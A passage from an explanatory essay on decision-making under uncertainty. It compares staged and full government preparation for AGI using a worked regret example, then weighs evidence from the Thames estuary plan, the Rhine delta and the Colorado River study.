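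In the invented example, staged preparation cost 50 in the abrupt future because the government responded in time. If it responds too late and the cost rises to 110, staged preparation still has the smallest maximum regret, 50 compared with 60 for the full programme. But it now has the lowest average cost only if the probability of the stall is between about 44% and 70%, a much narrower range than before. A government that can't act quickly therefore has a stronger case for the full programme, even though the programme may not suit the new method.

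Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start immediately with measures they can finish quickly. This advice is sensible, but it requires governments to choose some measures before they have seen the signposts.

### Have these methods improved real decisions?

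It is very hard to show that a planning method works. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier RAND study which found that even following a plan for years proves little without a competing plan to compare it with. London's estuary plan has no such comparison, so nobody knows how a conventional plan would have done there. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on a simplified version of the Rhine delta, which they call a first tentative test.

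The Thames plan is good evidence for the more modest claim that a government can write down its assumptions, check them and change its deadlines before a disaster. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 programme* reports that ten years of early repairs, finished in March 2025, helped to keep the defences working and gave better value for public money. That is the agency's account of its own work, and early repairs might have been worthwhile under a conventional plan too.

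RDM had a harder test on the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven American states. A federal study published in 2012 used it to examine thousands of combinations of river flow and water demand. According to RAND researchers who worked on the study, the analysis helped states with conflicting interests agree on which conditions would cause shortages and which measures would be worthwhile in most futures. The analysis did not settle who should give up water. In November 2025 the states missed a federal deadline for agreeing on how to share the river after 2026.
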